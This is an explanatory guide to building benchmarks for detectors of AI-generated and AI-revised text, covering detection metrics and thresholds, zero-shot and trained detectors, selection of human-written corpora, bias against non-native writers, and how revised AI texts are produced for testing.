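# How to design benchmarks for detectors of AI-generated and AI-revised text

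## What detectors do and what a benchmark for them contains

A detector of AI text is a program that estimates whether a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, wrote or revised a passage. Teachers, editors and researchers run detectors on essays, news articles and scientific papers. A benchmark for detectors is a collection of passages whose origin its builders know, along with rules for scoring a detector's answers. People wrote some of the passages without AI. Other passages are AI-generated, meaning that a model wrote them from a prompt, a title or a short opening. The rest are AI-revised, meaning that a person wrote them and a model then polished, rewrote or expanded them.

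### From a passage to a label

A detector gives each passage a detector score, which is higher the more the passage resembles AI text. It labels the passage as AI text if the score is at or above a threshold. Some products use several thresholds. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes the commercial detector Pangram, which scores passages from 0 to 1 and uses thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to label them human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI.

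A test with only two labels has to merge these four into two, and how it merges them affects the result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors very rarely gave these essays the plain label "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and GPTZero's less confident verdicts as well raised GPTZero's rate of false flags roughly tenfold.

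Two true origins and two labels make four possible outcomes. The research group Epoch AI ran a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, on 495 human passages from before 2022 and on 297 passages that language models had written from a prompt of a few words. The counts were these:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text | 296 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 297 |
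| Human text | 19 (false positives) | 476 (true negatives) | 495 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, here 296/297, or 99.7%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, here 19/495, or 3.8%. Each rate uses a single row of the table, so neither changes if the builders add more human texts of the same kind. Adding a different kind of human text can change the FPR. Of the 19 false flags, 16 fell on fiction, where the FPR was close to 10%, and only one fell on scientific writing.

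Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so someone has to choose where to set it. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on work by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, describes two methods. The first picks the threshold at which TPR minus FPR is largest. The second starts from the user's tolerance for each error. For example, a school that fears false accusations might cap the FPR at 1% and accept the resulting TPR. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the first method, setting each detector's threshold on the same texts it is then graded on. This is convenient for comparing detectors, but a user with unlabelled text has no way to find those thresholds.

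A detector can therefore rank texts well and still mislabel many of them. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) tested a detector on short texts from a domain, or kind of writing, that was new to it. At the default threshold of 0.5, the detector caught only 48.0% of the AI texts, but its ROC AUC was 0.995. ROC AUC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so random guessing would give 0.5. The detector missed so many AI texts because the threshold was too high, even though it ranked the texts almost perfectly.

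### Zero-shot detectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Glimpse* (2024) gives an example in which the model assigns 0.37 to "Joe", 0.24 to "Biden" and 0.11 to "Donald" after "President", and spreads the rest over other tokens. Running a finished passage through the model gives the probability of each token in it. A zero-shot detector computes its score from these probabilities and needs no labelled examples. The simplest kind averages their logarithms, on the theory that language models favour likely words more than people do.

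The trouble with a plain average is that some passages are predictable whoever wrote them. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compared each passage with alternatives that could have stood in the same place. Their score is

$$d(x)=\frac{\log p_\theta(x\mid x)-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Here $x$ is the passage and $p_\theta$ is the scoring model, an existing language model that supplies the probabilities. The passage's log-probability, $\log p_\theta(x\mid x)$, is the sum over all positions $j$ of the log-probability of the actual token $x_j$ given the tokens before it, $x_{<j}$. The method makes an alternative passage $\tilde x$ by drawing a replacement token at every position from a sampling model $q_\phi$, which may be the same model as $p_\theta$. Each replacement is drawn and scored given the real tokens before it, so the alternative's log-probability is $\log p_\theta(\tilde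 x\mid x)=\sum_j \log p_\theta(\tilde x_j\mid x_{<j})$. The mean of these log-probabilities over the alternatives is $\tilde\mu$, and their standard deviation is $\tilde\sigma$. The score measures how many standard deviations the real passage's log-probability lies above the alternatives' mean.

In the "President" example, suppose one further word takes the remaining probability of 0.28 and the passage is a single token long. Using natural logarithms, the alternatives have a mean log-probability of −1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.36. "Joe", at −0.99, scores about +0.9, and "Donald", at −2.21, scores −2.5. One word is not enough to tell who wrote a passage, but small preferences add up, because the gap in the numerator grows with the number of tokens while $\tilde\sigma$ grows only with its square root. If every position had this same spread and each of the writer's words had a log-probability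 0.1 above the mean, the score would be 2.8 after 100 tokens and 5.6 after 400. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that their detector became more accurate as passages grew longer.

In tests, AI passages scored around 3 and human passages around 0. A threshold with a false positive rate of 1% detected 87% of the stories written by ChatGPT.

This gap depends on how words are drawn from the generator, the language model that produced the text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitate Before Detect* that common sampling settings favour likely words. A generator that chose each word exactly in proportion to the scoring model's probabilities would score about zero on average, the same as the human texts. Chen and colleagues add that newer models often use certain phrases, such as "delve into", that an older scoring model rates as improbable, which also lowers the score.

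Later results support this. In 2023, Fast-DetectGPT had a ROC AUC of 0.99 against ChatGPT and 0.96 against GPT-4 on stories from the WritingPrompts collection. Zhao and colleagues tested it on stories from the same collection, with nearly the same method of generating AI text and the same small scoring model, and got a ROC AUC of 0.67 against GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models.

### Trained detectors

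A trained detector learns from labelled examples of human and AI text to give the two groups different scores. It can learn any difference between the groups, whether or not that difference will persist in newer models. If GPT-2 wrote all the AI examples, a verbal habit peculiar to GPT-2 reduces the training error just as effectively as a property common to all machine writing would, and the finished detector will depend on that habit. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the drawbacks of training, along with a tendency to fit the topics of the training texts.

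*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) attributes part of the problem to the training objective. The usual methods train a scoring model to imitate the generators in the training set rather than to tell AI text from human text. On the paper's benchmark, MIRAGE, two older detectors trained on GPT-2's output had ROC AUCs of 0.55 and 0.47 on AI-generated text, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The paper's own detector was trained on the same texts as the detector of Chen and colleagues, but its training optimized the detection score directly. It reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for theirs. So training does not necessarily limit a detector to one generator's patterns, but checking whether it has requires a test that includes generators not used in training.

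Zero-shot detectors can also perform much worse in some domains than in others. In the 2026 tests by Zhao and colleagues, a zero-shot detector based on how highly the scoring model ranks each token had a ROC AUC of 0.88 on scientific abstracts and 0.51 on Yelp reviews. Bao and colleagues were therefore too hopeful when they called zero-shot detectors immune to the losses that trained detectors suffer on new domains.

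### What outsiders can learn about commercial detectors

Vendors disclose a fair amount about their detectors. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the product as a trained neural classifier, lists the domains of its human training texts, and reports that it was tuned to make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative. Pangram has also released two lightweight models, with their training data and code, for non-commercial use. But the commercial product's training texts remain private, so an outsider cannot tell whether they include a given benchmark. The paper also warns against trusting a public benchmark as a current measure of detector performance, because anyone can train on it.

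Sources can disagree about even a detector's basic method. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, which measure how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a deep neural classifier trained on human and AI text. These accounts conflict even though the company had by then published its own paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

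Outsiders can test a detector by submitting texts of known origin and counting the errors. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) submitted 5,000 human-written abstracts to Pangram, which falsely flagged one. Pangram missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of the abstracts that language models had rewritten, depending on the field, and the miss rate varied strongly with the version of the language model. Where a vendor returns a score as well as a label, outsiders can also set their own threshold, as *SnapJudge* (2026) did with Pangram 4 on mathematical writing. With the vendor's own labels, Pangram 4 caught 32.4% of AI-written proofs when it received text extracted from PDF files. The company's own tests found a detection rate of 99.66% for AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes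 only one mistake*. The two rates can both be correct because the tests used different texts.

Results of this kind also may not stay reproducible. The Decoder reported that Pangram 3 would remain available only until 30 September 2026, so people outside the company can't count on being able to repeat a test of it after that date.

A benchmark needs known labels because comparing detectors with each other doesn't measure their accuracy. When *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran Pangram and GPTZero on the same 1,000 articles, they disagreed on 118. Pangram labeled 108 of those as AI, while GPTZero labeled them as human. Either Pangram had flagged many human-written articles or GPTZero had missed many AI ones, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

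### The parts of a benchmark

Take an invented example, a 150-word paragraph from a 2016 newspaper about a council's decision to close a bridge. It enters the benchmark as one of the human texts, in the news domain, and its date all but rules out help from a language model. It also serves as a source text, the human original from which generators make AI versions. Each version answers to a task. For generation, a model receives the first 30 words and continues the story. For polishing or rewriting, it receives the whole paragraph and an instruction to keep the meaning. Every resulting passage carries a label, and a careful builder records the task and the generator beside it. A detector then scores all the passages, here with made-up scores and a threshold of 1.5:

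| Passage | Generator | True label | Detector score | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraph | none | human | 0.4 | human |
| Continuation from 30 words | GPT-5 | AI-generated | 2.9 | AI |
| Polished version | GPT-5 | AI-revised | 0.9 | human (missed) |
| Rewritten version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AI-revised | 1.8 | AI |

The last part is the metrics, which summarize the scores in a few figures. The TPR is two out of three and the FPR is zero out of one. The ROC AUC is 1 because every AI version scores higher than the original, even though the detector missed one of them. A real benchmark repeats this for thousands of paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues used 16,000 human texts from four domains and gave each to one of four generators, for a total of 32,000 passages. A cell is one combination of domain, revision type (the kind of change requested) and generator, such as news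 polished by GPT-5.

Labels cause trouble because the benchmark's builder has to decide whether an AI-polished paragraph counts as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova et al., 2026) found that existing datasets use different definitions, which are sometimes unstated. The detectors it tested often did well under one definition and poorly under others. Vendors also change their definitions. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Pangram's makers raised the amount of AI help a text needs to be labelled "lightly AI-assisted". A benchmark that counts every polished text as AI would record that deliberate change as a loss of accuracy.

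### From 30-token openings to broad test sets

Benchmarks for detectors have broadened over time. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues gave four language models the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and tested whether their detector could tell the continuations from the originals. Bao and colleagues used the same procedure that year, adding ChatGPT and GPT-4 as generators. RAID, from 2024, contains over 10 million texts from many domains and generators, according to *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026). Also in 2024, Chen and colleagues studied rewritten, expanded and polished text. MIRAGE followed in 2025 with 17 generators, five domains and both generated and revised text. Dycke and colleagues have since collected texts that people and models wrote together, with the full history of edits. Zhao and colleagues still used short openings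 as prompts in 2026, but with far stronger generators. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that any fixed collection quickly becomes outdated as models, prompts and editing habits change.

A high score on one of these sets does not guarantee good performance on other text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports a detector that scored 97.34 out of 100 on one benchmark, on a measure that combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct, but concludes that benchmark accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to real use. *CrisisFake* (2026) shows how far performance can fall. On social media posts about disasters, a detector called OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of the AI texts and 37.8% of the human ones, and its ROC AUC was 0.521, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the problem. A school or journal that consults a benchmark wants to know how a detector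 will perform on its own essays or manuscripts, which the benchmark does not contain. The benchmark's designers therefore need to work out what would make its score predict performance on other text.

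## Choosing domains and human-written texts

A detector's FPR depends on the kind of human text, so the choice of human texts starts with the intended use. A university testing a detector needs essays by students like its own, including those who write in a second language, at the length its courses require. A shopping site testing the same detector needs reviews, which are short and informal, with the slang and mistakes left in. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) set a minimum of 350 characters for Amazon reviews and removed emojis and web addresses. That is reasonable for research on detectors, but a site that screens every review would learn nothing about the shortest ones. A journal needs abstracts as authors submit them. Published abstracts are easier to collect, but reviewers and copy editors have usually influenced them.

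A benchmark can make a useless detector look good if its human texts are poorly chosen. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested a simple word-frequency classifier and a commercial detector, Plagramme, on Czech. Both had an FPR of 1.0% on texts from the Czech National Corpus, which is mostly newspapers and magazines and was also the source of the classifier's training texts. On thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, Plagramme's FPR was 4.0% and the classifier's was 80.2%. English detectors can also have a high FPR on academic prose. The best model in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) detected every GPT-3.5 text in an academic test set but falsely flagged 24.4% of the human paragraphs, which came from scientific papers published before 2022.

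### What a domain label mixes together

A label such as "student essays" combines a topic, a genre, a typical length and a population of authors. Any of these can affect detector scores, and a benchmark that varies them together can't show which one did.

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on 208,166 pairs of human and AI texts, sorted into 41 groups by author or style. One detector, Desklib, recognised 85% of the human essays by students who were not learning English and 77% of those by English learners. It recognised only 35% of short conversational human texts in standard American English and 20% of those in African American English. (These figures are the paper's "recall", which its discussion implies is the share of human texts recognised as human.) Genre and length are more likely than dialect to explain most of the 65-point gap between the first group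 of essays and the African American English texts, because 50 of those points also separate the essays from the texts in standard American English. A benchmark that compared only the first and last groups could lead readers to attribute the whole gap to dialect. Topic mattered much less, as Desklib recognised between 86% and 89% of human blog posts about arts, education, engineering, the internet and law.

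It makes sense to define a domain by genre and to record each text's topic, length, author group and writing task separately. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, had models from four families write Russian texts for 45 tasks, changing only how each task was worded. Scores moved in one direction under three of the four scoring methods and in the opposite direction under the fourth. The study used only machine text, so human writers may respond differently. Still, a lab report written to a fixed template and a free essay about the same experiment are better treated as two domains.

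### How many domains and how many corpora

The number of domains depends on how broad a claim the benchmark has to support. *DetectRL* (2024) used four, each represented by one corpus: scientific abstracts, news, stories and Yelp reviews. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) used 21 domains with 200 human paragraphs each. The wider design can reveal a domain where a detector fails badly, but it has too few texts per domain to rank good detectors there, since an FPR of 1% would produce only two false flags on average. For a single use, a few genres with many texts each are more informative. A domain is worth adding if the detector will be used on it in practice and the builder can find enough texts to report a separate FPR for it.

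Each domain needs several corpora because any single corpus has its own peculiarities. Al Ali and colleagues trained a neural detector on the Czech National Corpus. Its false positive rate was 0.3% on other texts from that corpus and 27.8% on online news, although much of both could fairly be labeled "news". A text's source can also reveal whether a human or a machine wrote it. In Kirichenko's collection, a classifier given only the name of each text's source separated human from machine texts with a median ROC AUC of 1.0.

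A builder with three corpora can report a false positive rate for each. If the rates are 1%, 1% and 9%, the average of 3.7% doesn't describe any of the corpora, and the third needs a closer look. It also helps to test detectors on sources that were kept entirely out of their training data. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, separated its training and test texts by topic but not by website. As the paper acknowledges, its false positive rates apply to new topics but not necessarily to new sources.

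### Older texts and changes in human writing

Many benchmark builders accept only texts from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models existed earlier, but few people used them for ordinary writing. But the cutoff doesn't guarantee good material. About a third of the human passages that *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* sampled were defective, and some read like machine translation, so a person may not have written them. Reading 100 random passages from each corpus would expose a problem of that size.

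A drawback of old texts is that writing changes, so testing on them can understate how often a detector will falsely flag new ones. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained a detector on sentences from 2010 scientific abstracts and their AI rewrites. It falsely flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% of those from 2020, before chatbots could have influenced them. This was a small detector judging single sentences across a ten-year gap, so the size of the increase may not carry over to commercial products.

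Published writing has also changed since chatbots spread. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at a conference on human-computer interaction, and found that the prose changed more between 2016 and 2026 than in other decades. Vocabulary began to shift before any author used a language model, then shifted faster. In natural language processing, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that changes in published papers largely matched the changes a model made when it improved 3,000 human passages. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a similar result for 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. It also notes that some words associated with ChatGPT later became less common, perhaps because authors adapted.

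These studies can't separate people who now write differently from people who let a model revise their text, and detector flags can't either. Plagramme flagged 4% of Czech thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 and 11% of those from 2023–2025. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9% to 15% of recent abstracts, but it does not count these as confirmed false positives. If AI wrote 10% of a supposedly human collection, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 1% = 10.4% of the collection, and a benchmark builder who trusted the human labels would overstate the false positive rate about tenfold.

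### Verifying recent texts

Recent texts need evidence of human authorship beyond a date, and a signed statement from the writer is weak evidence. Applicants in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* signed a statement that they had not used generative AI, yet a detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of them in the 2025 cycle. Benchmark builders also should not use a detector to remove suspected AI texts from the human collection. If a detector wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 genuine essays and the builder discards those 30, the detector's false positive rate on the remaining essays will be zero instead of 3%.

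A recording of the writing process is better evidence of human authorship. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) used keystroke timing to look for signs of planning and revision. On a corpus of 4,971 writers, the method reached a ROC AUC of 0.83, which is too low for assigning labels on its own. Condrey also works for a company in this field. Saved drafts, such as the edit histories that Dycke and colleagues collected, are further evidence, though someone can still retype a chatbot's answer.

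The most secure option is to watch people write on computers without access to AI. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying writers for verifiable text, and they warn that paid writing will differ from ordinary writing. Supervised essays also differ from ordinary writing because they are usually timed. A sensible benchmark uses older texts for most of its human-written set, adds a smaller verified set from the current year, and reports results for the two separately.

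### Reused corpora and memorised text

Research in this field often uses three public collections. XSum contains news articles with short summaries, and WritingPrompts contains stories from an online forum. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset built on 536 Wikipedia articles, according to *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025). In 2024, *Learning to Rewrite* criticised the reliance on these collections as narrow and dated. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) still reused sets of 150 text pairs from all three, and *ARB* (2026) again drew on XSum and WritingPrompts. Reuse saves work and lets researchers compare new results with old ones. But a detector may have been trained on these texts, in which case its FPR on them will be too low.

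Zero-shot detectors can make the opposite error. A language model that has memorised a passage assigns high probabilities to its words, much as it does to its own output. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.9 at every position and one alternative the remaining 0.1, each actual token's log-probability is a third of a standard deviation above the mean. Over 100 tokens, the Fast-DetectGPT score is then √100 × 1/3, or about 3.3. AI passages scored around 3 in tests by Bao and colleagues, so the detector would probably label this human passage as AI.

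*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) tested another zero-shot detector, Binoculars, on 11 famous texts and found that it classified three, including the US Constitution, as machine-generated. Ordinary news articles are less likely to be memorised word for word, and it is hard to prove that a model is familiar with text it hasn't memorised. Al Ali and colleagues found that a language model predicted Czech Wikipedia and online news more easily than the national corpus, and suggested that the model's training data had included such text. But the model predicted thesis abstracts even more easily, so formal style may explain part of the difference.

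A reused corpus can therefore make trained detectors look better than zero-shot ones even when the two would do equally well on new text. Benchmark designers can check for this by comparing the FPR on public texts with the FPR on unpublished texts of the same genre, length and period. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID. Because RAID is public, this result could reflect either the detectors' accuracy or their prior exposure to the texts. The admissions essays are stronger evidence because they came from private files. Pangram falsely labelled at least one essay as AI for 0.3% of applicants from before ChatGPT's release, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%.

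### Author groups and the TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence that detectors treat groups of authors differently comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). The paper tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written as practice for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average FPR was 61% on the TOEFL essays, while the detectors classified almost all the American essays correctly. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays. These were easier for a language model to predict than the other TOEFL essays, which suggests that a limited vocabulary makes writing look machine-made.

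The two sets of essays also differed in the writers' ages, the task and the source, so first language may not explain the whole gap. The sample was small as well. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) makes this criticism and cites later work in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme on the original essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, a smaller gap than in 2023 but still a large one. In Czech, they found no consistent gap. Plagramme's FPR was 2% for non-native writers and 1% for native schoolchildren. Czech learners' essays were harder for a language model to predict than native ones, probably because of their grammar and spelling mistakes. The admissions study found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for people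 who had taken an English test. Those applicants were applying to a selective master's programme, so they may write better English than the average learner.

In these results, the size of any penalty for non-native writers depends on the detector, the language and the writers' proficiency. A benchmark therefore has to measure it for each detector, using native and non-native groups that answered similar tasks at similar lengths.

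### Professional editing of non-native writing

Many non-native researchers pay an editor to correct their English before submission. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used this practice to change the style of a text while keeping its author and content. They obtained the original and professionally edited versions of 135,389 documents by non-native writers from the editing service Wordvice, which employs one of the three. The documents date from 2018 to 2025 and have a median length of 950 words. Academic editing accounts for 53% of them and admissions editing for 38%, so "academic manuscripts" is a mixed domain. The editors could use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite text.

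The study ran 13 public detectors, none of them commercial, and converted each one's output to a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5. These are the shares of documents flagged as AI, in percent:

| Detector | 2018–2022, original | 2018–2022, edited | 2023–2025, original | 2023–2025, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Log-likelihood | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
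| Entropy | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GLTR | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7 | 30.1 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| LastDE+ | 19.5 | 26.4 | 22.1 | 24.1 |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DiVeye | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| BiScope | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Binoculars | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 92.7 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| MAGE (trained) | 21.9 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
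| RADAR (trained) | 75.8 | 70.1 | 76.6 | 75.0 |

The flags on texts from 2018–2022 are false positives. Those on texts from 2023–2025 may not all be, since some authors may have used AI. The paper also gives a second set of figures for 2018–2022, which differs for several detectors. In that set, MAGE's figure is 7.6% instead of 16.7%, and DiVeye's rises slightly with editing instead of falling.

The extreme rates depend heavily on how the study converted the scores. Its rule for log-likelihood flags any text whose average log-probability per token is above −5. Al Ali and colleagues used a different scoring model and measured averages between −2.3 and −3.5 for human texts, so this rule would flag nearly any competent prose. The conversion for Binoculars, as printed, appears to be reversed. Low values on the original scale indicate AI text, but the formula turns them into low AI scores. The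 US Constitution, at 0.76, would score 0.23 and count as human. Unless the researchers reversed the scale beforehand, the near-zero FPR for Binoculars is not evidence of accuracy.

The changes within a detector are more informative. Editing human documents made MAGE rate them as less like AI text and Fast-DetectGPT rate them as more like it. The drop in MAGE's average score grew with the amount of editing, from 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents to 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth. The change in false positive rate can depend on the threshold, although Park and colleagues argue that it doesn't. For example, if a detector already flags every original, its false positive rate can't rise after editing. Changes in average score avoid this problem.

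The study shows that human editing can raise or lower a detector's score. A benchmark for journals should therefore record whether an editor worked on each text and, where possible, include the versions before and after editing. The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native writers fare worse, and it has no AI texts, so it can't give a ROC AUC.

### A sampling plan for student essays

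Suppose a university wants to test detectors on undergraduate coursework in English of 500 to 1,000 words. It chooses three genres as its domains and two author groups, and collects 4,500 human texts:

| Genre | First-language writers, before ChatGPT | English learners, before ChatGPT | First-language writers, 2026 | English learners, 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 600 | 600 | 150 | 150 | 1,500 |
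| Reflective essays | 600 | 600 | 150 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Reports based on sources | 600 | 600 | 150 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,800 | 450 | 450 | 4,500 |

Each group's 600 texts come from three unpublished collections of 200, two of coursework from different universities and one of typed exam scripts. Students write the 2026 texts under supervision, on computers without internet access. No student contributes more than one text, and speakers of any one first language write at most a quarter of the learners' texts. The university matches the two author groups' texts on length and subject, and records each learner's level of English and any editing help.

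If a detector's FPR is 1% for first-language writers and 3% for learners, the university should see about 18 and 54 false flags, respectively, among the older texts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A single collection of 200 texts would give about two false flags at 1%, so it could reveal only a gross failure. Measuring rates well below 1% requires larger samples.

To check for changes over time, the university compares the FPRs on the 900 supervised texts from 2026 and the 1,200 older exam scripts, since students wrote both under similar conditions. If the rates are close, the 3,600 older texts are a reasonable substitute for current writing. If the 2026 rate is clearly higher, the university should base its decision on the recent texts and collect more of them.

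## Defining and producing AI-revised text

Once the human texts are chosen, the builder has to make AI versions of them. Most benchmarks use some mix of four tasks: generating, polishing, rewriting and expanding. What the model receives and what it may change define each task. Take this invented news item of 23 words:

> The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Tuesday because two of its arches have cracks. Nobody could say when it will open again.

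A model might return these versions, which are also invented:

| Task | What the model receives | What it may change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | The first six words | Everything after the opening, including the facts | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Monday evening after a lorry hit the parapet. Engineers expect repairs to take six weeks. |
| Polishing | The whole item | Grammar and word choice, but not the content or its order | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Tuesday because two of its arches are cracked. Nobody could say when it will reopen. |
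| Rewriting | The whole item | All the wording and the order, but not the facts or the rough length | Cracks in two arches led the council to shut Mill Lane bridge on Tuesday. There is still no date for its reopening. |
| Expanding | The whole item | The length and level of detail, but not the existing content | The council closed Mill Lane bridge on Tuesday because two of its arches have cracks, forcing drivers to find another way across the river. Nobody could say when it will open again, and residents fear a long disruption. |

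Only three of the 22 words in the polished version come from the model ("are", "cracked" and "reopen"), so a detector has very little AI-written text to detect. The expanded version keeps the whole original and adds 15 words, some of them about a river and worried residents that the reporter never mentioned. A benchmark builder who wants expansions to stay faithful to the source has to ask for that in the prompt and check the results.

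### Why the prompts have to be public

Papers use these names for different requests. Chen and colleagues asked models to polish texts in a randomly chosen style, such as "academic" or "lyric", which allows much more change than the polishing in the table. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* uses "light editing" for a revision whose prompt asked for better prose and required at least some changes, without limiting the model to grammar.

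Methods of generating text vary just as much. Chen and colleagues gave models the first 30 tokens of a text. *SnapJudge* gave them the full source of a scientific paper with one passage removed and asked them to write that passage. A model given the theorem and the argument around it has much less freedom than one continuing a news story. *SnapJudge* also describes its edited test texts by how they were made. Starting from 1,500 proofs and 1,500 prose passages, models edited individual sentences, rewrote the whole passage, or regenerated it from an outline of its logical steps. Regeneration from an outline falls between revising and generating, because the model receives the writer's ideas but none of the sentences.

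A benchmark has to publish its exact prompts, any options it drew at random for each text, and any filter it applied to the resulting texts. Without them, a reader who sees that a detector catches 70% of "polished" texts can't tell whether the revising model fixed commas or replaced every sentence.

### How ImBD's texts were made

Chen and colleagues built their dataset to train and test ImBD, the detector they introduced in *Imitate Before Detect*. In the procedure they describe, GPT-3.5 first writes an instruction of the kind a user might type, in one of ten styles and with a limit of 15, 30 or 50 words. One example was a request for help "refining paragraph with vivid descriptions". The generator then receives the instruction and the human text.

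The prompts in the paper's appendix show that only polishing works this way. For rewriting, the model gets the same instruction for every text, which is to keep the details and the approximate length. For expansion, it gets a fixed instruction to "expand but not extend" the paragraph in a random style, and it isn't obvious what that means.

Varying the instruction helps because users word their requests differently, and a detector that does well against one fixed prompt may have learned the effects of that prompt. But it can also produce unrealistic requests, since few editors would ask for a news report in a lyric style. Unlike its polishing instructions, ImBD's rewriting prompt doesn't ask for a new style, so the "polished" texts may differ from their sources more than the "rewritten" ones do.

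The human texts for testing came from XSum, WritingPrompts, SQuAD and PubMedQA, a set of questions and answers about biomedical research. Six models revised them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families.

For training, the team collected 500 paragraphs of about 300 words that had appeared online before 2019, and had GPT-3.5 polish each one. Academic papers supplied 57.3% of them and blogs 14.2%. Training on these pairs adjusts a small language model, GPT-Neo, so that it prefers the polished version of each pair to the original. For a polished text $x_m$ and its original $x_h$, training minimises

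$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_m)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_m)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_h)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_h)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training, $\beta$ is 0.05, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the polished text by 20 and lowers that of the original by 20, the expression becomes 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. Both texts in a pair have the same content, so the model can reduce the loss mainly by learning which wordings GPT-3.5 tends to use. ImBD then uses the adjusted model to compute the same kind of score as Fast-DetectGPT.

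### Results by task

Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *DetectZoo*, a toolkit that puts 61 detectors of AI text, images and audio behind one interface, reran these tests on the texts that Chen and colleagues had released. The table gives the ROC AUC on XSum news articles, averaged over the six generators:

| Task | Fast-DetectGPT, original | Fast-DetectGPT, rerun | ImBD, original | ImBD, rerun |
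|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Polishing | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Expansion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Generation | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

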